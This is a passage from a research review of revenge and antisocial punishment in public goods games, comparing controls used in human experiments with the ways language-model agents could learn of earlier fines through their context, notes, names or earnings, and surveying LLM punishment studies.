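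The version with five punishment stages shows how direct revenge becomes antisocial punishment. In one round, player A gave 12 tokens and player D gave nothing. A fined D in the first stage, D fined A back in the second, and they kept alternating through the fifth. D's two fines count as antisocial because A had contributed more. In another round, a player who gave 15 tokens and a player who gave 5 had the same kind of exchange, again with two antisocial fines. Denant-Boemont and colleagues chose these exchanges to illustrate escalation, so the examples don't show how common it was.

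Players in that version assigned an average of 0.77 points in the fifth punishment stage, up from 0.53 in the second. Some of them had apparently waited to punish until nobody could retaliate.

### How often people hit back

Nikiforakis gave players a more direct chance to take revenge. Students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten rounds in groups of four. After the first punishment stage, each player learned who had punished them and could then punish only those people.

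In groups that the computer redrew every round, people retaliated after 25% of 136 punishments. In fixed groups, they retaliated after 30% of 91. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports an overall rate of about a quarter. Redrawing groups made little difference because people could retaliate before their group broke up, so stranger matching protects punishers only if nobody can retaliate within the same round.

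In the fixed groups, 41% of retaliations used more points than the original punishment, compared with 13% among strangers.

The 2004 paper doesn't report how often people retaliated against cooperators. In experiments like the Zurich one, most punishers contribute more than the people they punish, so much of the retaliation against them would probably count as antisocial. Confirming this would require comparing the contributions of the two people involved in each retaliation.

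### Feuds in pairs and in groups

In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) compared retaliation in groups of four and in pairs. In total, 96 biology students played in groups and 42 in pairs. Each person either contributed one euro or gave nothing, and five punishment rounds followed. Everyone then moved to a new group or pair with people they hadn't met before.

Fehl and colleagues counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the second player retaliated and the first punished again. They found 71 vendettas in the groups and 12 in the pairs, or about 0.99 per group and 0.11 per pair each time people played the game.

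Most of this ninefold difference comes from groups having more possible feuds. A group of four contains six pairs, so the group figure is about 0.16 vendettas per pair, only about 1.4 times the rate among people who played in pairs.

People in pairs also had less reason to start punishing. About 78% of them contributed the first time they played, compared with 48% in the groups. The smallest possible punishment cost 50 cents in pairs and 10 cents in groups. Among people in pairs who were fined, 65% retaliated in the first game and 59% in the second. The rate then fell to between 11% and 20%.

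This comparison doesn't test whether hiding names works, because players in both games could see who had punished them. Hiding names would be pointless in a pair, since there is only one possible punisher.

For the groups, Fehl and colleagues also report who punished whom in the first punishment round:

| First-round punishment | Number of acts | Share that led to a vendetta |
| --- | --- | --- |
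| Contributor punished a non-contributor | 106 | 23% |
| Non-contributor punished a contributor | 26 | about 50% |
| Both had contributed, or neither had | 42 | about 50% |

The last two rows, which count as antisocial under the "same or more" definition, make up 68 of the 174 acts, or 39%, before anyone in the group had been punished. Some people may have carried a grudge from an earlier group into the second or third game. The figure also depends heavily on ties in contributions, which are common when everyone gives either one euro or nothing. Non-contributors punishing contributors account for only 15%.

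Antisocial punishment led to a vendetta about twice as often as punishment of free riding did. Fining a cooperator may therefore cause revenge, even when the fine itself wasn't revenge.

Each additional ten cents that a player had spent punishing someone in the first round was associated with about 1.6 times as much punishment from that person in the second. After controlling for this provocation, non-contributors still punished contributors more than twice as heavily as contributors punished each other. Only one round of punishment had taken place before this, so no older grudge between the same two people in that group could have been left out of the regression. Some of the remaining punishment could still be pre-emptive retaliation or anger at other people's fines.

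Players could hold grudges for more than one round. About ten people punished heavily in the fifth punishment round of the second and third games, when players could guess it would be the last. Of this punishment, 26–30% was revenge for the previous round and 40–47% was revenge for earlier ones. A regression that includes only the previous round's punishment, like the one for the sixteen cities, would miss this delayed revenge.

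The rules of the game also matter a lot. Fehl and colleagues cite an experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann in which most people avoided starting feuds, and there were only 0.03 vendettas per group. In that experiment, the punishment rounds continued only while someone kept punishing, and players could spend all their remaining money on one punishment.

### Punishment that nobody hears about

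The opposite approach is to keep people from learning that they have been fined. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, did this with 132 students from Boston-area universities. The computer randomly redrew the groups of four after every round, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

In the Observed condition, 44 people learned after every round how much punishment they had received. In the Unobserved condition, 88 people learned only their total punishment after ten rounds, not who had punished them or when. They then played ten more rounds.

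Suppose Anna fines Dan in round 2 of the Unobserved condition. Dan's screen shows his earnings without the fine, so he doesn't know about it and can't avenge it in round 3, on Anna or anyone else. Anna also has no reason to hope that the fine will make him contribute more in round 3 or deter him from punishing her. The fine also can't start a chain of retaliation through the session, which could still happen under perfect-stranger matching.

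Dan can still suspect that someone has fined him, and if he contributed very little, he might take revenge for a fine he only imagines. Withholding information therefore prevents reactions to actual fines but not to expected ones.

People punished at least as much when nobody could see the results. Averaged over the rounds, the share of people who punished someone was about 13 percentage points higher in this Unobserved condition, and contributions were 4.3 tokens higher.

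These results do not show that hiding fines makes people more cooperative or more willing to punish. When fines were hidden, contributions were 3.7 tokens higher in the opening round of a ten-round set, before feedback within that set could have had any effect. The share of people who punished in that round was also higher, at 35% against 20%. These figures combine first and second sets, so some people had already played ten rounds under their condition. The instructions may have changed people's expectations, or the participants in the two conditions may have differed. There were only two Observed sessions, and contributions in one of them were similar to those in the Unobserved session held on the same day.

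Fudenberg and Pathak report how often punishment fell on someone who had given less than the average of the other three group members. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the share that fell on everyone else:

| Share of punishment aimed at players at or above the others' average | First ten rounds | Next ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed (two sessions, one of which played only ten rounds) | 8%, 22% | 17% |
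| Unobserved (four sessions) | 8%, 7%, 12%, 5% | 2%, 15%, 6%, 5% |

This is perverse rather than antisocial punishment, because the person punished is compared with the average. It made up 5% to 12% of punishment in the first ten Unobserved rounds, when nobody had yet learned of a fine. Some people therefore punish relatively generous people without having learned of any fine against themselves.

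The share was higher on average in the Observed condition, as expected if some of it were revenge. But this is very weak evidence, because the two Observed sessions differed more from each other than the two conditions' averages did. In a regression, each token a player gave above the others' average lowered their chance of being punished by about two percentage points in both conditions.

Learning about past fines didn't seem to make people punish generous players more either. In the Unobserved condition, the average share was about 8% before people learned their total fines and 7% afterwards. If displaced revenge were common, the share might have risen. But a ten-round total may provoke less anger than a fresh fine, and the groups had changed many times by then.

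Boston is also a difficult place to look for an effect. It had the least antisocial punishment of the sixteen cities, so hiding fines there can't reduce it much. Running the same experiment in Athens or Muscat would be more informative, particularly if the researchers compared each target's contribution with the punisher's.

### Which control blocks which kind of revenge?

The table below covers the controls in all of these human experiments. Aimed revenge is punishing someone you know punished you, and blind revenge is punishing someone you guess did. Displaced revenge is punishing people in a new group for punishment you received in an earlier one, and pre-emptive retaliation is punishing someone because you expect to be fined. Except in the No Revenge row, the entries assume one punishment stage per round, because a second stage lets people retaliate before their group changes.

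| Control | Blocks aimed revenge? | Blocks blind revenge? | Blocks displaced revenge? | Blocks pre-emptive retaliation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden punisher identities | Yes, except in pairs | No | No | No |
| Own punisher hidden, punishment of others visible (No Revenge) | Yes | No, and it may help people guess | No | No |
| Label reshuffling in a fixed group | Partly, because contributions can reveal who is who | Partly, for the same reason | Does not arise within one group | No |
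| Random stranger matching | Mostly, but players can meet again | No, though it rarely reaches the punisher | No | No |
| Perfect-stranger matching | Yes | No, though it never reaches the punisher | No | No |
| Punishment received revealed only after ten rounds | Yes, until then | Yes, until then, except for imagined fines | Yes, until then | No |
| First punishment round of a repeated game | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody has played with punishment before | No |
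| One-shot game | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody has played with punishment before | No |

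## How can a language-model agent retaliate when the human rules are copied?

A language-model agent can retaliate for an earlier fine if the text it reads before deciding contains a trace of that fine. The controls used with people restrict who meets whom and what appears on the screen, but not what the agent's prompt contains. A program can move an agent to a new group every round and still paste the whole session into its prompt. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that earlier turns and stored notes change how agents play. The evidence for other ways a fine could lead to retaliation is mostly indirect.

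### What a model knows about earlier rounds

A language model produces its answer from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is all the text it receives for that decision. Playing a round doesn't change the weights, so an agent with no stored memory has only the information about earlier rounds that its context contains. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) supplied this information by adding both players' choices and scores to the prompt after each round.

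Write $h$ for the history of a session, $x(h)$ for the context that the program builds from it, and $P(a \mid x(h))$ for the probability that the agent chooses action $a$. Let $h'$ be the same history without the fine. If the two contexts are identical, then

$$P(a \mid x(h)) = P(a \mid x(h'))$$

and the fine can't have affected the decision. A program can guarantee this by starting a fresh context that contains only the rules and the current contributions.

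Using a fresh copy of an agent rules out revenge more strictly than any human experiment can, because the copy has no memory of earlier events and doesn't know the other players. A student who plays a single round may still be angry about something that happened that morning, and the Russian villagers knew some of the other people in the room. But if the program continues the old conversation, the agent can reread every earlier round word for word, which human participants usually can't do.

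Software may add its own text to a model's context, even in a new conversation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to identify who wrote anonymous texts. In an early run through the programming tool Claude Code, the model quoted the account owner's email address in its answer about a text the owner had written. The researchers then ran most of their tests through the direct programming interface to keep account details out of the context.

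### Six ways a fine can reach a later decision

If four agents play the public goods game with punishment under the rules used for people, six kinds of text could reveal an earlier fine or help an agent work out who imposed it.

| What the context contains | Example | Human control it can undo | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier turns | "Round 3: you gave 4 tokens and lost 15 to punishment." | One-shot game | Tested, in games without punishment |
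| A summary or stored note | "Lesson from the last game: generous players will fine you." | Perfect-stranger matching | Tested, with notes about other games |
| Another player's decision or reasoning | "I am player 1. I will fine player 4, who gave the least." | Hidden identities, one-shot game | Inferred |
| Fixed names | "Player 2 fined you in round 3. Player 2 gave 20 this round." | Label reshuffling | Inferred |
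| Earnings totals | "You gave 4, the others gave 20, 16 and 8, and you earned 20.2." | Withholding news of fines | Inferred |
| A recognisable style or pattern of play | Two messages with the same odd phrasing, or one player who always gives 17 | Label reshuffling, hidden identities | Recognition tested outside these games |

### Earlier turns in the context

Akata and colleagues ran an early test of how a model responds to a single bad act. GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Its opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

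This experiment can't separate retaliation from self-interest, because defecting was also the most profitable response to a partner who kept cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in four games of up to 500 rounds. It varied how many past rounds the agents could read, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. One of the games was a public goods game without a punishment stage, so the agents could retaliate only by cooperating less. The table shows how often they cooperated in that game.

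| Model | No past rounds visible | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 5% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% |

Every model cooperated more with two visible rounds than with none. Five of the seven cooperated much less with 80 visible rounds than with two. Across all four games, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten.

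Deleting the history therefore removes reasons for trust as well as reasons for revenge. If agents with a fresh context punish differently from agents in a continuing conversation, revenge is only one possible cause, because the two groups may also contribute different amounts.

The harm done by a long history may not come from revenge either. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning. As the history grew, words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent, while words about cooperation became rarer. The researchers also suggest that a context full of defections makes another defection more likely, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their text. A context full of fines might similarly lead an agent to fine someone who never fined it.

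In another test, three copies of the same model played the public goods game together. One copy could read two past rounds, and the others could read 80. With GPT-OSS-20B, the copy with the short history cooperated 33 percentage points more often than the others. Because the copies had the same weights and played the same game, the difference presumably came from the history each could read.

### Summaries and stored notes

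Starting a new conversation doesn't rule out revenge if the program copies notes from the old one. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) had agents play a ten-round public goods game with punishment, in some cases after three simpler games. After each simpler game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the records and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences. The program put the lesson at the top of every agent's prompt in the next game.

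| What the agents had before the final game | Average earnings in the final game |
| --- | --- |
| No earlier games | 211.7 tokens |
| Three earlier games and the lessons from them | 153.6 tokens |
| The same games, with generic advice instead of lessons | 251.1 tokens |

The generic advice consisted of lines such as "Consider your options carefully." Since the games were the same, the lessons seem to have done the damage. One agent cited them to argue that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy", although it had yet to see its new group do anything. Madmoun and Lahlou found this sort of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they coded from agents with lessons, and in under 5% from agents with generic advice. (They also list a cooperation rate of 0% for both sets of agents. That can't describe the whole game for the agents with generic advice, because a group that never contributes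 earns at most 200 tokens per player.)

The lessons from the earlier games passed on an expectation of bad treatment, which is enough for pre-emptive retaliation. They couldn't pass on a grudge about a fine, because those games had no punishment stage. A note recording who had fined whom could presumably pass on such a grudge.

An agent can also pick up a grievance from notes about a game it never played. If Opus 4.1 had written that generous players fine everyone else, every agent would have received the warning, including those that nobody had fined. In a human experiment, this would be like giving each participant a stranger's complaints before the first round.

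Stored records can also cover the other players. In one condition of *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways to sustain cooperation, agents meet new partners every round and can read about their past interactions. With a similar record in a punishment game, Dan would know whom Eva had fined in earlier rounds. He couldn't take revenge on her, because she has never fined him, but he would have much better grounds for expecting a fine than a participant in a human perfect-stranger experiment would.

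### Shared contexts and private reasoning

A carelessly written program might use one conversation to play all four roles in turn. When it gets to Dan, the context already contains Anna's decision to fine him and her reasons for it, so hiding names in the results table is useless. Because the players no longer decide simultaneously, Dan can take revenge by punishing Anna in the same round, even in a one-shot game.

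This channel is an inference from how contexts work. Akata and colleagues avoided it by sending each player a separate prompt.

An agent's own reasoning could also make retaliation possible. Suppose Dan writes in round 3 that player 1 probably fined him. If the program keeps that sentence, Dan rereads his guess in every later round and may come to treat it as a fact.

In related work, Liu and colleagues found that when agents could read 80 past rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in one game if it gave only its decision, but only 6.9% of the time if it wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that written reasoning tends to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. This game produced the most extreme result for that model, and they didn't test whether keeping old reasoning in the context reduces cooperation further.

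### Names and earnings

Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts gave every agent a player number and included all past contributions and punishments, so an agent could look up who had fined it and punish that player. In the final round of one game, an agent noted that it had been "heavily punished" despite contributing about as much as the average. It then contributed nothing, and said this was because there were no future rounds. The agent had evidently noticed the fines, but they may not have affected its decision.

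Removing the players' numbers may not be enough. An example history in the prompts from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) lists the other players' contributions, without names, as 10, 14 and 8 in the first round and 9, 11 and 6 in the second. If a program keeps such lists in the same order, the second contribution always belongs to the same player, and its position identifies that player.

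The example also includes what the agent earned. It gave 12 tokens in the first round and earned 25.6, which is exactly what the rules imply without a fine. If the figure had been 16.6, the agent could have worked out that nine tokens were missing and that it had received three deduction points. In the notation of the payoff formula, the number of points received is

$$\frac{(20 - c_i) + 0.4\sum_j c_j - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - \pi_i}{3}$$

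For Dan in the first example with Anna, Ben and Carla, this gives (35.2 − 20.2) / 3 = 5 points.

A running total reveals the same thing, because an agent can subtract last round's total from this round's. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told agents the total contribution, their own gain and their accumulated points after every round. Their game had no punishment, but if a researcher added a punishment stage and kept this format, each agent could calculate its fines.

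This matters most when copying the Unobserved condition of Fudenberg and Pathak, in which people didn't learn of their fines until ten rounds had passed. In many other human experiments, players are already shown how much punishment they received, so they learn nothing more about it from their earnings. None of the experiments with agents tested whether agents do this subtraction without being prompted.

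### Recognising a player by style or play

If agents can send each other messages, their writing may identify them even when their names change every round. Desai and colleagues gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models, and asked which model wrote each one. Three of the five named the correct lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They were much worse at naming the exact model. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, was right for 10.7% of all texts, and for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

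Knowing the lab would be enough to identify an agent in a group with one agent from each company, but not in a group of four copies of one model. Messages in a game would also normally be much shorter than a news article, which should make recognition harder. But Desai and colleagues gave their models no list of candidates, while an agent in a group of four has only three others to choose from.

In a group that mixes agents and people, an agent might recognise a person. Fable 5.2 named the correct account for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and it did best with very active users.

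Agents may also be recognisable by how they play. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) compared Gemini and OpenAI models in repeated games in which players cooperate or defect. When the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini's probability of cooperating after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, while the OpenAI model became more forgiving. But the researchers found this difference by analysing whole tournaments, and an agent in a ten-round game has much less evidence.

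Contribution patterns should help agents find a punisher at least as much as they help people. An agent with the full history can read that somebody gave 17 tokens in rounds 2, 3 and 5, which a person would have to remember. We don't yet know whether agents actually use the patterns this way.

### When every player is a copy

In a human perfect-stranger session, the 24 participants have led different lives, and any two of them meet at most once. If 24 agents run on one model, they share all their weights and differ only in their contexts. Dan and Eva are then strangers if each context counts as a separate player, but if the model counts as the player, Dan meets the same player, himself, in every round.

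The distinction matters once Dan knows from his context that all the players are copies of the same model. Suppose Anna fined him in round 1 and he meets Eva in round 2. He could reason that Eva would have fined him too, because she is the same model. If he punishes her for that, he takes revenge on the model that fined him, but in a conversation that had nothing to do with the fine. Human experiments have no equivalent, and it is unclear whether to call this aimed or displaced revenge.

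Copies could also make pre-emptive retaliation more likely. If Dan would fine somebody who gave 4 tokens, he has good reason to expect a copy of him to do the same.

Long and Teplica tested whether this kind of information affects cooperation. In their first two studies, two different models played a 20-round public goods game in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round. The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing against themselves.

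In the first study, when both players had instructions to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less on average if told it was playing against itself. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, it contributed about 3.0 points more. In the second study, with reworded instructions and no written reasoning, these differences shrank to about 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more.

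The third study used four real copies of each model. When instructed to put the common good first, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing copies of itself. In the two-player studies, it had contributed less against its supposed self. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Knowing that the others are copies can evidently change behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. These games had no punishment stage, so the effect on revenge is unknown.

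Copies might also recognise each other without any announcement. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and its subtitle refers to the "incapability" of AI self-recognition. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that some newer models can recognise their own lab's writing, though they rarely name the exact model.

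Twenty-four copies of a model answering the same prompt show how much that model's answers vary, not how much 24 people would differ. Teo found that raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's answers more random, spread the answers around one typical choice but didn't reproduce the mix of types in a human group.

### Ignoring a record and removing it

A researcher might keep the conversation going and add the line "This is a new game with new players, so ignore everything above." This rules out revenge less reliably than deleting the earlier text. Once the text is deleted, the contexts with and without the fine are identical, so the fine can't affect the decision. With the instruction, the contexts still differ, and the researcher has to rely on the agent to ignore the difference.

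Liu and colleagues came closest to testing deletion. In a game about trust, they let agents read 80 past rounds but replaced the first 78 with invented records in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, but less so when they kept more of the real rounds. The number of visible rounds stayed the same, so length alone can't explain the earlier decline. But adding invented rounds, unlike deleting the real ones, gave the agents new reasons to trust, which may explain some of the recovery.

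Neither this test nor the one with generic lessons compared deleting the text with telling the model to ignore it. The claim that instructions are less reliable than deletion is therefore an inference, and instructions may work well for some models. Models can also read about past harm without retaliating. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen models mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated at high rates.

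Models also differ in how much a stray detail changes their answers. Desai and colleagues changed every year mentioned in 190 texts to 2026 and asked the models again whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four answers, no more than when the researchers simply repeated the question. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 answers.

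An instruction to ignore the past might draw attention to it. In Long and Teplica's first study, the program repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repetition as a hint. In one game, it counted the reminders and remarked on their "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". References to reminders appeared in only 41 of 18,000 rounds, but the researchers removed the repetition from their second study.

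### Knowledge of the experiments themselves

Even with an empty context, a model keeps everything it learned in training, which can be surprisingly specific. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, with no web access and no list of candidates. Experiments on antisocial punishment have been public for many years and are very probably in models' training data. A prompt closely matches the sixteen-city study if it describes a game with 20 tokens per player, a return of 0.4 and fines that remove three tokens for each token spent.

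Suppose a fresh agent reads that it gave 4 tokens, that the others gave 20, 16 and 8, and that it may now deduct points. Published papers describe low contributors in this position punishing high contributors, and often discuss revenge as the reason. The agent might deduct points from the player who gave 20 because low contributors usually do so in such accounts. This would look like blind revenge, even though nobody had ever fined the agent.

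If the context does contain a fine, the same knowledge might lead the agent to retaliate because people in the papers do. That would be revenge in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without the fine. But because the agent would be imitating those people, its retaliation would be weak evidence of how it would respond to harm in a situation that doesn't resemble a famous experiment.

There is little evidence that models behave this way. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and argues that they retrieve a response that suits the type of game instead of working one out. The largest version contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, which is consistent with the theory of repeated games. But it generally didn't cut its contribution when the prompt announced the final round. Some smaller versions punished higher contributors more heavily from the first round, before anyone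 could have fined those versions.

Teo's other results are evidence against the models simply copying human data. Contributions in the human data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. A model reproducing the published results should have shown the same decline. Teo also notes that the study describes the models' behaviour and can't show what produces it.

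Madmoun and Lahlou saw something similar in their agents' reasoning. One agent with no earlier games wrote that it had no past behaviour to go on and would contribute half its tokens to encourage the others. Among the agents with generic advice, 83% of the coded reasoning was textbook reasoning like this. Such reasoning could come from memorised accounts of the game, but an agent that worked out a sensible opening for itself might write much the same thing.

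## What have punishment experiments with language models found so far?

We don't yet know whether language-model agents take revenge in these games. At least five experiments have let models pay to punish another player. The one closest to the human design found that some small models punished high contributors more than low ones. It also found almost no correlation between being punished and punishing others in the next round. But those agents probably couldn't see their earlier fines when they chose whom to punish, and so couldn't retaliate for them. Two other experiments gave agents a record of past fines, but neither reports how much of the punishment fell on cooperators.

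### Qwen models in the sixteen-city game

Teo had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play the game used in the sixteen cities. Groups of four agents, all copies of one model, stayed together for ten rounds. Teo told the agents in the prompt that targets would not know who had punished them.

Teo reports a targeting slope and a retaliation correlation. The targeting slope is the number of extra punishment points a player received for each extra token contributed, so a positive slope means that more generous players received more punishment. The retaliation correlation is between the points an agent received in one round and the points it assigned in the next.

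| Model size | Targeting slope in round 1 | Targeting slope over all ten rounds | Retaliation correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32B | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 14B | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 7B | −0.54 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 3B | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 1.5B | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.5B | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Over all ten rounds, high contributors received more punishment than low contributors in the 1.5B, 7B and 14B groups, but the reverse was true in the 32B groups. In the 1.5B groups, contributing ten more tokens was associated with receiving about six more punishment points, which took nearly 19 tokens from the target.

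Teo concludes that the agents weren't retaliating, for two reasons. The correlations are close to zero, which is informative only if the agents knew about their fines. Also, the 1.5B and 14B models already punished high contributors more in round 1, before anyone had been fined, which is sound evidence for those two sizes.

### Could the agents see their fines?

According to the paper's appendix, it reproduces every prompt the agents received. The punishment prompt lists the agent's own contribution in the current round, the contributions of "Member A", "Member B" and "Member C", and the price of punishing. It doesn't mention earlier rounds, though the contribution prompt lists them, including what the agent earned in each.

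Teo doesn't say whether the program sent every prompt in a fresh context. If it did, a fine in round 3 couldn't directly affect whom the agent punished in round 4. Fresh contexts seem likely, because the contribution prompt repeats all the rules and the whole history each time, which would be unnecessary in a continuing conversation.

A fine could still have an indirect effect. Suppose the earnings in the contribution prompt include losses from punishment. An agent might notice that it earned less than expected and contribute less in the next round. The punishment prompt would then show this lower contribution, and the agent might punish differently because of it. Once all four current contributions are known, though, the earlier fine adds nothing:

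$$P(p_{ij,t} \mid c_t, R_{i,t-1}) = P(p_{ij,t} \mid c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the four contributions in round $t$, and the other symbols are defined as in the regression on the sixteen-city data. An analyst who fully controlled for contributions would find no effect of earlier fines, even if the model would retaliate strongly when told about them.

Teo's correlation doesn't control for contributions, so it could differ from zero even if agents remember nothing. An agent that contributes a lot in every round may keep receiving fines from a model that targets high contributors. If high contributors also tend to punish more, receiving and giving punishment will be correlated.

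This could explain the correlations of −0.13 at 7B and 0.12 at 14B, or they could be noise. Teo gives no standard errors. The main experiment used 24 groups for each combination of settings. If the punishment results come from the same number of groups, each correlation is based on 864 pairs of consecutive decisions. If those pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.07, and both correlations would be further from zero than that. But agents in the same group react to each other, so the true margin is probably wider.

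The program also recorded zero punishment when it couldn't extract a number from an agent's reply. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes and correlations because they are relative measures. That is true of their direction, but the added zeros do affect their size. If half of all decisions became zeros at random, the slope would be half as steep, and the correlation would normally shrink too. The paper doesn't report how many replies were unreadable.

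Teo is probably right that the agents weren't retaliating, but the likely reason is that they didn't know about their fines when they punished. The experiment can't show what the same models would do if they knew.

If each punishment decision was made in a fresh context, it was effectively a one-shot game, and the experiment controls for revenge unusually well. The agent also wasn't told in the punishment prompt that the other members could punish, so it had little reason to retaliate pre-emptively. The positive slopes over all ten rounds, not only those in round 1, would then need an explanation other than revenge.

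### Were the models punishing cooperation?

The punishment prompt also doesn't explain what the pot does. An agent with no other context would be told that Member A put 14 tokens in the pot, but not that each token paid 0.4 tokens to every player. It might infer this, since the game is well known. But people who punish antisocially have just read the rules and usually know that their target's contribution benefited them. If a model wasn't told that contributing benefits the other players, it is hard to interpret its punishment as hostility to cooperation.

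Missing information may also explain why punishment didn't make these agents contribute more. Average contributions in the final round were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with the punishment stage than without it, whereas Teo cites a rise of about 12 tokens in human experiments. None of the printed contribution prompts mentions punishment. If the agents saw only those prompts, they didn't know when contributing that low contributions could be punished. (The human benchmark is also generous, since punishment didn't work in all of the sixteen cities.)

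The effect on contributions also depends on the word the prompt uses for a fine. The figures above are for "deduction". With "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.0 tokens in the final round, slightly more than its 15.6 with no punishment stage. The 14B model contributed 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". Teo finds no consistent pattern in these differences and attributes the lower contributions to the economic cost of punishment. But at 14B, changing the word changed contributions more than adding the punishment stage did.

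The targeting slope is also different from the usual measure of antisocial punishment, which compares the target's contribution with the punisher's. Take the group in which Anna gives 20 tokens, Ben 16, Carla 8 and Dan 4:

| Only punishment in the group | Targeting slope | Antisocial by comparison with the punisher? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna assigns five points to Ben | +0.125 | No, because Ben gave less than Anna |
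| Dan assigns two points to Carla | −0.05 | Yes, because Carla gave more than Dan |

The slope can therefore be positive without any antisocial punishment, or negative despite some. To get the usual measure, Teo would need to count how often each agent punished someone who had given at least as much as it had. This should be possible with the existing data, because calculating the payoffs must have required the program to record who punished whom.

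The 7B result is especially hard to interpret because the slope is −0.54 in round 1 and +0.54 over all rounds. Revenge could explain the change, but that is unlikely if agents couldn't see their fines. Pooling the rounds could also reverse the sign. For example, everyone might give about 10 tokens and receive one punishment point early in the game, then give about 15 and receive three later. A regression on all rounds would then give a slope of 0.4, even if generous players received no more punishment than others within any single round. The first-round slope may rest on differences of a few tokens, because copies of one model tend to open with similar contributions.

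Teo treats the targeting results as secondary and says they need replication, because the slopes change with model size and with the wording of the prompt. The paper is a single-author working draft about one family of models released in 2024. It gives some evidence that models that haven't been fined can still punish high contributors, but it doesn't measure how common antisocial punishment is among language models.

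### Five designs compared

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Madmoun and Lahlou used a standard public goods game with punishment. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had agents with assigned strategies split restaurant bills and let them punish those who ordered expensive meals. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models one chance to punish someone who had not cooperated.

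| Study | Groups | Labels | Earlier fines shown when punishing | Punishers identified | Punishment of cooperators reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teo | Fixed, 10 rounds | Letters A to C; unclear whether they stay with the same players | None in the printed prompt | No | Only as a slope |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Same seven agents for 15 rounds, but they choose a subgroup each round | New numbers each round | Own fines from the last five rounds, and everyone's punishment totals | No, though the totals give clues | No |
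| Madmoun and Lahlou | Fixed, 10 rounds according to the rules | Fixed player numbers | Punishments from all earlier rounds | Apparently, but the exact format isn't printed | No |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Fixed groups of four, 10 rounds | Names | Unclear for earlier rounds | Within a round, so that others can react | Only as something the instructions required |
| Li and Shirado | One-shot | One possible target | None | Not applicable | No, because targets had always behaved uncooperatively |

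Only the experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Madmoun and Lahlou gave agents both a record of past fines and a free choice of whom to punish. Researchers could therefore use the raw data to look for revenge, but the published results don't separate punishment of cooperators from other punishment.

Many other experiments leave punishment out. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for example, three agents play a repeated public goods game and see its full history, but they can only contribute or keep their money. Teo's draft from June 2026 appears to report the most recent experiment with a punishment stage. None of the five punishment experiments tested a model released in 2026, so current models may behave quite differently.

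### Agents that could see their fines

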